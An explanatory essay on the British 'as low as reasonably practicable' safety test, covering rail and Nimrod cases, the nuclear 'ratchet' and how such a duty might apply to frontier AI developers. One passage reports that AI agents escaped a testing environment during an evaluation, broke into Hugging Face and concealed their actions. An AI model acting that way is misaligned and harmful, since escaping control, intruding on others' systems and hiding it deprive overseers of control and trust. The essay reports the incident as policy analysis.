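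The closest American counterpart to the British test is Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), decided two years before *Edwards*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo of flour while the attendant was ashore. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving nobody on board. Hand said this depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

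In the same notation, the British test requires the precaution unless B is greater than P × L multiplied by the disproportion factor. A factory owner who left off the £9,000 press guard would not be negligent under Hand's formula, but would probably be breaking the law in Britain. Courts use Hand's formula to decide whether someone must pay for harm that has already happened, and the injured person normally has to prove negligence, whereas the British duty applies before anyone is hurt, and the duty holder bears the burden of proof.

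Hand did not put a number on any of his three quantities. He held that the attendant should have been on board during working hours because the wartime harbour was so busy. In *Moisan v Loftus* (1949) he conceded that only the burden of taking care could ever be estimated, and often not even that. In the same year, Asquith set out his own balancing test without enough evidence to measure either side. Both formulas began as descriptions of a judgement, and it was mostly economists and regulators who later turned them into arithmetic.

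### Disputes over the numbers

The disproportion factor is hard to defend in ordinary economics. If the law makes a firm spend ten times what people would pay to reduce their own risk, and the firm passes the cost on through higher prices or lower wages, people pay far more for the extra safety than it is worth to them. The same money might have prevented ten deaths elsewhere. In *ALARP—What does it really mean?* (2011), Michael Jones-Lee, an economist whose surveys helped establish the official British value of preventing a death, and the risk researcher Terje Aven examine what the principle can sensibly mean.

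One defence of the disproportion factor is that risk estimates are unreliable. HSE says that giving more weight to the benefits as the risk rises partly compensates for imprecision, since mistakes about large risks lead to more deaths. Aven has often argued that an expected number of deaths can hide how little the analyst knows, so a decision should not rest on that number alone. This is a good reason for caution, but HSE also asks duty holders to use cautious inputs. An analyst who triples the estimated frequency to be safe and then applies a factor of 10 raises the required spending thirtyfold, perhaps without noticing that both steps allow for the same uncertainty.

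A better defence is that the people at risk are often not the people who profit. A family living beside a chemical works did not agree to trade its safety for the company's savings, and a rule that only maximised total net benefit would let the company make that trade for them. This would justify some bias towards safety even if every estimate were perfect, but it does not explain why the factor should be 10 rather than 4.

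HSE's claim that society is especially averse to accidents with many victims is also open to doubt. In its guidance for chemical sites, now withdrawn, HSE acknowledged that research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead. Under HSE's general principles, judgements of gross disproportion should still reflect the aversion. If the research is right, a high factor for disasters needs another justification, such as the wider disruption they cause.

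Other critics have attacked the official value itself. According to *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, the human costs in the road safety figures still rest on a 1999 study by Carthy and colleagues. Carthy's team asked people what they would pay to avoid a non-fatal injury, and then what risk of death they would accept in a treatment for such an injury. The team combined the answers to get a value for reducing the risk of death. TRL thinks researchers could now do better by asking several sequences of questions in parallel and checking the results against each other.

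The engineer Philip Thomas and his co-author Vaughan argued in *Testing the validity of the "value of a prevented fatality"* (2015) that the study combined its answers in an unsound way and that the official figure therefore lacked a proper basis. Members of the original team, including Jones-Lee, published a rebuttal the same year.

Thomas had already proposed an alternative, the J-value, with Stupples and Alghaffar in *The Extent of Regulatory Consensus on Health and Safety Expenditure* (2006). It uses an index of life quality that rises with both income and life expectancy:

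**life quality = income^q × remaining life expectancy**

The exponent q describes how much people value income compared with time alive. A safety measure lengthens life expectancy slightly but costs money. The J-value is the actual cost divided by the highest cost that would leave life quality no worse than before, so spending is excessive when J is above 1.

Suppose q is 0.2, and a measure costs each person £100 a year, which is 0.25% of a £40,000 income. The measure breaks even if it raises life expectancy by 0.05%, or about a week for someone with forty years left. If it adds only two and a half days, J is about 3.

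The J-value takes income and life expectancy from published statistics, which is an advantage over the official value, which depends on how people answer unfamiliar questions about tiny risks. But someone still has to choose q, usually by inferring it from how people divide their time between work and leisure, and that may not reveal what they would pay for safety. The J-value also counts years of life instead of deaths, so saving a person of 25 is worth much more than saving a person of 75, whereas HSE's figure is the same for both. And because the method treats any J above 1 as excessive, a duty holder who followed it would lose the bias towards safety that "gross" disproportion is supposed to provide.

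For rare accidents, the value placed on preventing a death matters less than the estimate of the accident's frequency, which HSE's withdrawn note for inspectors said could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In HSE's example of a plant that could explode, doubling the value of preventing a death would raise the ceiling on spending from £93,000 to about £160,000. If the explosion were ten times as likely as estimated, the ceiling would be £930,000.

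## What has gone wrong where the test has long been used?

In the early 1990s British Rail had to do the same kind of sum for a real safety system as HSE does for its invented exploding plant. It decided against the system, and 31 people later died in a collision that the system would have prevented.

### Automatic train protection

Automatic train protection (ATP) is a computer system that stops a train from passing a red signal, going too fast or running into the buffers. After 35 people died in a crash at Clapham Junction in 1988, the official inquiry recommended fitting ATP across the network. British Rail tested it on the Chiltern and Great Western lines and found it worked. But according to the magazine StrategicRISK, British Rail expected a national system to cost £750 million and save about 50 lives, or roughly £14 million per life. The usual value of preventing a death was then about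 £700,000 on the roads and £2 million on the railways.

The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, advised that fitting ATP to the whole network was not reasonably practicable. It thought other safety investments would probably save more lives for the money, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament. The Transport Secretary had already told MPs that the accidents ATP could prevent caused only about 3% of deaths and injuries on the railways, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995). British Rail and ministers dropped the national scheme.

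In September 1997 a Great Western express passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express carried the pilot ATP equipment, but it was switched off. The pilot system came into full operation only as a result of the crash, according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*. Two years later, at Ladbroke Grove on the same line, a Thames Trains service without ATP passed another red signal and hit an express head-on. Thames Trains had commissioned its own cost-benefit assessment of ATP the year before.

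The railway had already paid for the equipment on the train at Southall, so that crash is not evidence against British Rail's calculation. Ladbroke Grove is a harder case. After that crash, Andrew Evans, a professor of transport safety, maintained that rejecting ATP had been correct (BBC News, 1999). The arithmetic mostly supports him. If British Rail had underestimated the danger by half and ATP would have saved 100 lives, each life saved would still have cost £7 million, more than three times the railway value. ATP would have had to save about 350 lives for the cost to fall to £2 million each.

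The law can, however, require a precaution that costs more than its benefit is worth. The £14 million was twenty times the road value but only seven times the railway value, and HSE's rule of thumb for high risks to the public allowed a factor of 10. On the railway value, ATP might therefore have been reasonably practicable. But railway safety managers used the higher value partly because train crashes can kill many people at once, so multiplying it by 10 would arguably have counted that concern twice. The fact that the money could save more lives elsewhere did not settle the matter either, because the test in *Edwards* compares a precaution with the risk it removes, not with other uses of the money.

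The calculation partly accounted for public concern through that higher value. According to HSE's withdrawn note for inspectors, on public concern a duty holder generally has to consider only the risk of many deaths at once, while HSE takes account of wider concern when it develops regulations. Something like this happened on the railways on 10 August 1999, eight weeks before Ladbroke Grove, when the government laid regulations for a cheaper device, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) (Hansard, 2000). Railtrack, which owned the track after privatisation, estimated that TPWS would prevent about 65% of accidents caused by passing red signals, at about 20% of the cost of ATP.

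Applying those percentages to British Rail's £14 million gives a cost of about £4.3 million per life saved for TPWS. Moving from TPWS to full ATP would have cost about £32 million for each further life saved. As with the sprinklers in the warehouse, a cheap partial measure made the better one much harder to justify. The joint inquiry into train protection after the two crashes still recommended moving to full protection, in light of new European rules on compatible railways.

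The disaster did not lead officials to put a higher price on railway deaths. HSE had used £2.65 million per death in its assessment of TPWS. It stopped encouraging the use of a higher figure after research into what people would pay and expert evidence to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, according to Hansard (2002). British Rail's sum was probably not badly wrong. People were angry because the railway had known how to prevent such a crash and had declined to pay for it, and no disproportion factor measures that.

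### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in flight over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was about a year old, but the analysis in it, unlike British Rail's, was unfinished.

Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official Nimrod review, which reported in 2009. His *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) describes the immediate cause of the accident as leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, he called it "an accident waiting to happen" and said its deeper causes were organisational and managerial.

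BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the safety case for the Ministry of Defence. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, found that the company had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that the work was full of errors. The Ministry's project team nevertheless accepted the case and treated the outstanding risks as tolerable and ALARP, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not stop it from doing so. The review concluded that the safety case was the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

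Nobody can honestly call a hazard ALARP before estimating its risk, because there is nothing to weigh the sacrifice against. The National Coal Board's evidence also lacked such an estimate, and the Board lost in court because of it. No one challenged the Nimrod team on this until after the deaths.

The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. As a result, the safety case became a paperwork exercise. A clean record of that length cannot rule out a yearly risk far above anything HSE would tolerate. A fleet with a 1 in 10 chance each year of losing an aircraft to a particular kind of fire would still have about a 4% chance of getting through thirty years without such a loss. Relying on the record also reverses the burden of proof that a safety case is meant to impose.

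Haddon-Cave recommended improving safety cases rather than giving up on them. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, he proposed "Risk Cases" that would be succinct, proportionate, easy to understand and "home-grown", with as few documents as possible. These changes would make a bad argument easier to spot, but an organisation could still accept one.

### Reverse ALARP

A duty holder can also do the comparison properly and then use it to take a safeguard away. Engineers call this "reverse ALARP".

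Suppose a chemical works spends £30,000 a year maintaining a gas alarm that prevents an expected 0.001 deaths a year. At HSE's current value for preventing a death, the benefit is £2,264 a year, or £22,640 with a disproportion factor of 10. The owner argues that the law would not require anyone to install the alarm at that price, so it cannot require the works to keep it.

The argument depends much more on the owner's estimate when it is used to remove a safeguard than when it is used to decide whether to add one, although it looks the same in both cases. If the accident is three times as likely as the owner thinks, the ceiling rises to £67,920 and the alarm has to stay. HSE accepts that errors of this size are common. An error that leads the owner to remove a safeguard makes the works more dangerous, whereas one that leads the owner not to add a safeguard leaves the works as safe as it was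 before. The owner also chooses which safeguards to examine, and has little reason to choose any that might turn out to be worth more than they cost.

HSE therefore says that a cost-benefit analysis can't be the only argument in an ALARP decision and can't undermine existing standards or good practice. If the alarm is good practice, the owner's calculation is irrelevant. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, from the nuclear regulator ONR, similarly allows an operator to depart from good practice on cost-benefit grounds only if the alternative is demonstrably at least as good.

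Where good practice does not cover a safeguard, the owner has more freedom to relax it, but according to the withdrawn note for inspectors, this would be exceptional. Its examples were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk. Both are changes in the hazard itself, whereas in reverse ALARP the owner relaxes a safeguard only because they are less willing to pay for it.

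### The ratchet in nuclear power

The rule against reverse ALARP has a drawback. If cost can never count against good practice, and each new plant's precautions become good practice for the next, standards can only rise. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) argues that this has happened in nuclear power, where ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet" that requires ever lower risks even when the benefit is negligible. The Prime Minister had asked the review's taskforce, led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety.

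Its clearest example is a radiation target for people living outside a nuclear site. ONR started from HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one death in a million per year. It combined this with the standard assumption that every sievert of radiation, however thinly spread, adds a 5% chance of a fatal cancer:

**0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year**

A transatlantic flight gives a passenger about 0.08 millisieverts, and the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. The legal limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year from regulated activities. The regulator lowered its targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because estimates of the danger had changed.

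Two more examples come from the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi-GE submitted for approval in Britain. Some ONR inspectors objected to the height at which the plant would lift spent fuel, citing a 30-centimetre limit at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. One solution would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR accepted the original design after much delay and expense. The designers also added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation, which reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

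A simple calculation gives reason to question those filters. One ten-thousandth of the public limit is 0.0001 millisieverts. On the standard assumption, avoiding that dose cuts a person's risk of death by 1 in 200 million, which is worth about a penny a year at HSE's current value for preventing a death. Even if a million people received the full benefit, a disproportion factor of 10 would justify spending only about £113,000 a year. Fingleton does not give the price of the filters, but the test as HSE describes it would not have required them at any price.

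Fingleton found that most ALARP arguments in the nuclear industry are qualitative, and that operators often add a safeguard because they expect arguing with the regulator to take more effort. But the Atomic Weapons Establishment pressed for proportionate earthquake protection on one programme and saved about £94 million and nine months.

The review's case studies are hard to check because it does not reference the material behind them, partly so that people could speak freely. Some of its most striking figures, such as £700 million for protecting fish at Hinkley Point C, concern environmental law rather than ALARP.

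### What the taskforce proposed and what changed

The taskforce wanted the government, rather than regulators, to define tolerable risk for nuclear power. Regulators would then presume that a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level was ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" to think otherwise. The taskforce also wanted regulators to review their numerical targets and operators to use cost-benefit analysis more.

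Fingleton's most far-reaching recommendation was to replace gross disproportion with plain proportionality. New regulations would require duty holders to consider the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost and difficulty of a measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. Fingleton supports this partly with Lord Mance's remark in *Baker*, which he misreads in the same way as Elliott and Appleby. Nail (2025) points out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the change would matter well beyond the nuclear industry.

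The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle but softened this one. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers rather than abolish it. (The paper's summary reverses the test by saying that the *benefit* must not be grossly disproportionate to the cost.) The government called the 0.02 millisievert target overly conservative and promised that an expert panel would report by June on how the industry should interpret tolerable risk. It kept the legal dose limits, the radiation model and HSE's tolerability framework.

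In July, before the panel's findings arrived, ONR (2026) proposed raising the off-site figure from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. It also proposed renaming its objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels", to make clear that they are guides for inspectors, not targets for operators. Once a plant meets a level, inspectors should not seek further improvements. Under the radiation model the government kept, 0.1 millisieverts means a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000, five times HSE's broadly acceptable level. To set the new figure, ONR considered the potential doses around nuclear sites, how accurately doses can be measured in practice, and both existing facilities and modern designs. Like the 2006 reduction, the proposed increase was not based on a new estimate of the danger.

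Progress elsewhere was slow. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that by late September the definitions of risk were more than 90 days late, and that a think tank judged that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had advanced significantly. ONR did publish a policy that month stressing that good practice is a regulatory concept, not a legal requirement, and it planned to finish revising its safety principles by the end of the year.

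Defenders of the existing practice say the old targets were only for inspectors to judge when to stop pressing for improvements. Fingleton replies that both sides treated them as goals, which the names "target" and "objective" encouraged. In its *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025), the regulator, ONR, defended the need for robust, independent assessment. It acknowledged that an outside review had found it prone to perfectionism and risk aversion, but noted that operators seldom use the procedures for challenging its decisions.

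Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, researchers associated with the University of Sussex, reject the case for reform more broadly. In nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that it rests on assumption instead of evidence, plays down safety risks and never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. Their last point is relevant to the proposal to let a "desirable activity" count against a safeguard, because someone has to decide how desirable the activity is. It doesn't justify a filter worth a penny a year to each person it protects.

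### Who does the weighing

The test can lead to too little spending on safety or too much, because the duty holder weighs the risk against the cost of reducing it, and duty holders' incentives differ between industries. The people responsible for the Nimrod safety case wanted to finish it, and they could call a risk ALARP without anyone effectively checking. Nuclear operators face a demanding inspector, and Fingleton observes that many are near-monopolies with little financial reason to resist unnecessary costs. They often find it easier to add an extra filter than to argue against it.

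A frontier developer pays for its own safeguards, competes on speed and could harm many people outside the company. Unless someone independent can examine and reject its reasoning, the developer has more reason to repeat the Nimrod team's mistakes than the nuclear industry's. A strong regulator would reduce that danger, but it would also have to be willing to tell a developer when a further safeguard is not worth having.

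## Does any "reasonably practicable" duty already apply to AI?

British employers who use AI at work already have a "reasonably practicable" duty, because the 1974 Act applies to whatever technology they use. Whether a company developing frontier models has a similar duty to the public is much less certain, and depends mostly on how far section 3 of the Act extends.

### Employers who use AI

HSE says in its statement on AI that employers must assess the risk from any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. This includes dealing with cyber security threats. HSE hopes AI risk will eventually stop being novel, so that employers can manage it like any other risk. Its researchers have studied about 250 cases of AI in the industries it regulates, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*. The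 main uses were maintenance, safety management, controlling machinery and process plant, and monitoring workers.

Suppose a warehouse installs software that sets a faster working pace for 40 staff. Each person's yearly chance of an injury that causes a week or more off work rises from 2% to 4%. That is 0.8 extra injuries a year, or about £36,500 at HSE's value of £45,600 each. Returning to the old pace would cost the warehouse £70,000 a year in lost output, just under twice the benefit. The employer would probably have to slow the work down, and could not avoid this on the grounds that another company wrote the software.

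Most employers won't have such good injury figures for a new system, and they don't yet have much good practice to follow instead. HSE is helping to develop international standards and plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI. The previous version of its statement, from December 2025, did not mention this guidance. HSE also plans to study how people at hazardous sites perform when they leave some of their thinking to AI.

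The statement lists research, trials and work with other regulators, but no prosecution or enforcement notice over AI. That absence may be weaker evidence than it seems that the duty has not been enforced where AI is involved. If a robot controlled by AI crushed a worker, HSE could prosecute the employer under section 2, and the charge would not need to mention AI.

### The Australian definition and the New South Wales law

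The British Act never defines "reasonably practicable". Australia has a definition in section 18 of the model Work Health and Safety Act, a template that every state and territory except Victoria has adopted. A duty holder must weigh all relevant matters, including:

1. how likely the risk is to occur
2. how much harm it might cause
3. what the duty holder knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways of eliminating or minimising it
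4. whether those ways are available and suitable
5. after assessing all of this, what they cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

A company that sets a safety budget first and then looks for measures that fit it has therefore done the steps in the wrong order. The third item would be important for an AI developer, because the developer could not plead ignorance of a danger that a standard test would have revealed.

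The Australian statute itself contains the word "gross", so the definition also avoids the British dispute about whether judges added it without authority. But the word "including" leaves room to argue that a cost can count against a measure before it becomes grossly disproportionate. Australian prosecutors must also prove that the accused could reasonably have done more, whereas in Britain the accused must prove that it could not. Evidence about safeguards for frontier models is thin, so the burden of proof could easily matter more than the word "gross".

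New South Wales has added AI to its work health and safety law. The Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 requires "persons conducting a business or undertaking", a wider group than employers, to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that digital work systems do not put a worker's health and safety at risk (SafeWork NSW, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*). OHS Reps' *NSW passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026* quotes the definition of such a system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform".

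The risks it covers include excessive workloads, performance metrics, surveillance and discriminatory decisions, as LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* explains. The warehouse with the faster pace would be a typical case. The Act also expands the rights of union officials with entry permits in relation to these systems, and requires the state regulator to issue guidelines on those rights.

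According to the law firm Holding Redlich, the Act received assent on 18 February 2026. The regulator could start work on the guidelines immediately, but the main duties begin on a date set by proclamation, which may come before the guidelines are ready. The firm also says that a business remains responsible for the safety risks even if an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work. The Act therefore applies to the business that uses the system, not the company that built the model, and it gives no new protection to a member of the public whom a model harms at home.

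### Could section 3 apply to a developer?

Section 3 of the British Act protects the public from risks created by the way an employer conducts its "undertaking", and courts have applied it well beyond factories. In 2007 a jury convicted the office of the Metropolitan Police Commissioner under section 3 over the operation in which officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber.

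An undertaking is roughly a business or enterprise, so training, testing and releasing a model are part of a developer's undertaking. It is less clear whether other people's use of the model is too. The closest precedent may be *R v Mara* (1987), in which a cleaning company left its machines at a supermarket and let the store's staff use them. A machine with a defective cable electrocuted a member of staff. The Court of Appeal held that leaving the machines for the store to use was part of how the company conducted its undertaking, even though its own cleaners were not present.

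A developer that runs a model on its own servers for customers is in a similar position. It arguably has more control than the cleaning company had, because it can monitor requests and switch the service off.

Open-weight models are more difficult, because the developer publishes the numbers that determine the model's behaviour and anyone can then run it. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), a flash fire burned a contractor's employee who was repairing a tank at a chemical plant. The House of Lords upheld the conviction of the plant's operator and treated the scope of an undertaking as a question of fact. Lord Hoffmann thought that the place where an activity happens would normally be very important. A stranger's computer is an unpromising place to find a developer's undertaking. The prosecution would do better to focus on the decision to publish the weights, which the developer certainly made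 as part of its business. (Section 6 has separate duties for designers and suppliers, mainly of articles and substances for use at work.)

Location also matters because the Act applies to Great Britain, with extensions to offshore installations and similar sites. A company that trained and tested a model in California, then released it over the internet, would argue that it had conducted its undertaking there. English courts can usually try a crime if a substantial part of the activity took place in England, as the Court of Appeal held in *R v Smith (No 4)* (2004), a fraud case. British staff or servers would help the prosecution, but might not be enough if the company made every important decision abroad. The prosecution's case would be strongest against a developer that makes its decisions in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, headquartered in London.

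Even then, section 3 covers only risks to health or safety. The Act defines personal injury to include any impairment of a person's physical or mental condition, so a prosecutor could probably include serious psychological harm. Lost savings, discrimination and a manipulated election would be outside the section unless they also endangered someone's health. Some of the catastrophes Buhl and colleagues have in mind, such as hundreds of billions of dollars of purely financial damage, would also be outside it.

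An incident from the summer of 2026 illustrates this limit. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that AI agents from an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. OpenAI had clearly lost control of the agents, but section 3 would probably not have applied even if everything had happened in Britain, because breaking into a technology company's computers does not normally endanger anyone's health. If the agents had broken into a hospital's computers, the prosecution could have argued that this put patients at risk, without having to show that any patient was hurt.

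A developer might also argue that the danger was unforeseeable. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, published a statement on liability for AI harms. It concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* The statement concerns private law, not crimes under the 1974 Act, but under *Chargot* the Act also covers only risks that a reasonable person would recognise and guard against. This defence would be weak for the gravest risks, because a developer that discusses biological weapons in its own safety policy could hardly call their misuse unforeseeable.

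It is also unclear who would bring such a case. HSE describes its role in AI mainly in terms of workplaces and the equipment used in them, and local councils, not HSE, enforce the 1974 Act in most offices. Google DeepMind has its offices in Camden, so on the face of it Camden Council would enforce any duty the company has under the Act to take precautions against biological weapons.

### What two parliamentary committees proposed in 2026

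The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The committee thought that five approaches might be necessary together:

- targeted laws against known risks
- a statutory duty requiring developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
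- an international convention on AI safety.

The report's summary states the duty to prevent harm without qualification. If Parliament enacted it in those words, a developer could break the law whenever its model caused harm, however careful the developer had been. Adding "so far as is reasonably practicable" would avoid this and bring the committee's proposal close to section 3, but with developers clearly included. Parliament could also extend the duty to financial and political harm, which section 3 does not cover.

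Those words alone would not recreate the system that HSE operates for chemical works. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and several concern things an inspector would need to enforce the duty. For example, the government has not defined which risks are acceptable and has no statutory power to examine models. The committee also found no requirement for developers to provide evidence of safety before release, no mandatory reporting of incidents and no power to halt a deployment. Without independent checks, a developer could claim to have done everything reasonably practicable and nobody could reject the claim, which is roughly what happened with the Nimrod.

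The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, as ministers did for the installations on Canvey Island.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, another group of MPs and peers, had reported two months earlier. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), says the law leaves developers too free to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to identify risks or prevent harm. It calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), says everyone in the supply chain should do the due diligence needed to prevent "an unacceptable risk to human rights". The requirements would depend on each company's role and the gravity of the risk.

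This duty would be wider than section 3 in one respect, because human rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination. But it may require less effort to reduce risk. Suppose a developer has brought a risk just below the unacceptable level, and a £10,000 filter would halve the remaining risk. A duty to prevent unacceptable risk would not obviously require the filter, but ALARP probably would. The committee's proposal therefore resembles HSE's upper limit without the duty to keep reducing risk below it.

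### The government's position

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models. According to Rough, the government had not introduced such a law as of October 2026. It had gained powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

In a September letter to the business committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that its chair, Liam Byrne, said after an October hearing that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November but had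 still not appeared on 1 December, when the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained about the delay.

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles: human control of AI at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and the use of AI for good. He presented them as the start of a conversation about global guardrails before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). None of the principles sets how much a developer must spend on reducing a risk.

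A week later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law on frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that Reynolds argued the country could lose access to the most advanced models because of such a law, that no country could pass one on its own, and that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Officials also feared that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, to lose its early access to American systems.

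Burnham's call for independent verification is compatible with this only if developers agree to the checks voluntarily or an international agreement requires them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or action when officials and the company disagree about its safety.

The worry about losing access is reasonable, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. It would also apply to a "reasonably practicable" duty, especially one that made a foreign developer prove in a criminal court that it could not have done more. But whether companies would leave depends on how much the British market is worth to them and how much the duty would cost. Byrne says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as it already does for imported toys.

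## Who proposes the test for frontier AI, and what exactly do they propose?

The British government does not want a law on frontier AI, so for now the test could apply to developers mainly if they, or another government, adopt a proposal for it. The proposals come from two groups of researchers. One works on AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI and takes ALARP from the literature on other dangerous industries. The other, at the University of York, is mostly safety engineers, whose field has used the test for decades. Most of their papers give ALARP a sentence or a paragraph and do not carry out the comparison for an actual model.

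In 2022, Heidy Khlaaf and colleagues published a hazard analysis that used safety engineering methods to identify the harm that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, might do. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applied the British ALARP test to neural networks and other complex models in safety-critical engineering. In that paper, the duty holder is whoever wants to introduce the model into a piece of work, and they must weigh its benefits against the harm expected from wrong or misused outputs. An engineer can attempt this because the model's use is known. If it estimates the strength of a bridge, for example, the danger is that it overestimates. A frontier model has no single use, which makes this weighing much harder.

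### A band between two thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe where ALARP could fit into a developer's largest decisions, such as whether to start a big training run or release a model. The developer would estimate the risk and compare it with two thresholds fixed in advance. ALARP would apply to risks between the two.

This is HSE's triangle, except that a developer below the lower threshold would need no further safeguards, whereas in British law the duty continues there too. Having two thresholds also means that the cost of safeguards affects only what a developer must do below the upper limit, and not where that limit is set. With only one threshold, a regulator could allow for cost only by making the threshold laxer.

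Koessler and colleagues describe ALARP as something many industries do, but do not recommend it. They note that it may encourage developers to keep reducing risk, and report criticisms that it is vague, makes people harmfully risk-averse and stifles innovation. In their scheme, a different rule could apply in the band, such as using the best available technology or obtaining the consent of the people affected.

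They recommend that developers use risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold describes something a model can do that should trigger extra safeguards. The aim is to limit risk, but capabilities are easier to test.

Suppose a developer decides that its model must not add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. It estimates that 200 people a year would attempt one. A model that raised each person's chance of success by 1 in 100 million would add 1 in 500,000 to the yearly risk, well within the limit. A model that raised it by 1 in 10 million would add 1 in 50,000, which is too much. The developer would set its capability threshold somewhere between the two and test for that level of biological skill. If a new model crossed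 the threshold, the developer would need safeguards that kept the added risk within the limit. For a model that added 1 in 50,000, the safeguards would have to remove at least half of the added risk.

Every number in such a calculation is uncertain, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A developer might leave a capability threshold unchanged despite a worrying risk estimate, because the capability was very beneficial or because the developer had good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it makes the upper threshold weaker than HSE's upper limit, which applies whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary cases.

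They also discuss which harms a threshold should include. It might cover harm to users and harm caused by malicious users anywhere in the world, but leave out indirect effects, such as workers losing their jobs to AI. They think the case for a threshold is strongest where a single event could do great harm and no company further down the supply chain could be held responsible.

As a check, they suggest that a developer that crosses a risk threshold could have to notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto, or to commission further tests from outsiders. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds.

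### Safety cases and the missing standard

Buhl and colleagues propose that, before a decision such as deployment, one team at the developer would write the safety case, a separate team or an outside auditor would review it, and senior management would decide. Under regulation, one official body could both review the case and decide, as happens with nuclear plants. The developer would have to argue that the system is safe enough, not just show that it had used the latest testing techniques.

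Buhl and colleagues say much less about what "safe enough" means. Citing Koessler and colleagues, they mention ALARP as the middle band in other industries' thresholds and describe it as requiring "all reasonable mitigations". That wording leaves out gross disproportion, so a developer cannot tell from it which mitigations are reasonable. They expect regulators to set the standard. If no regulator does, they expect developers to choose their own and reviewers to judge the choice. The standard could also be a comparison, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver.

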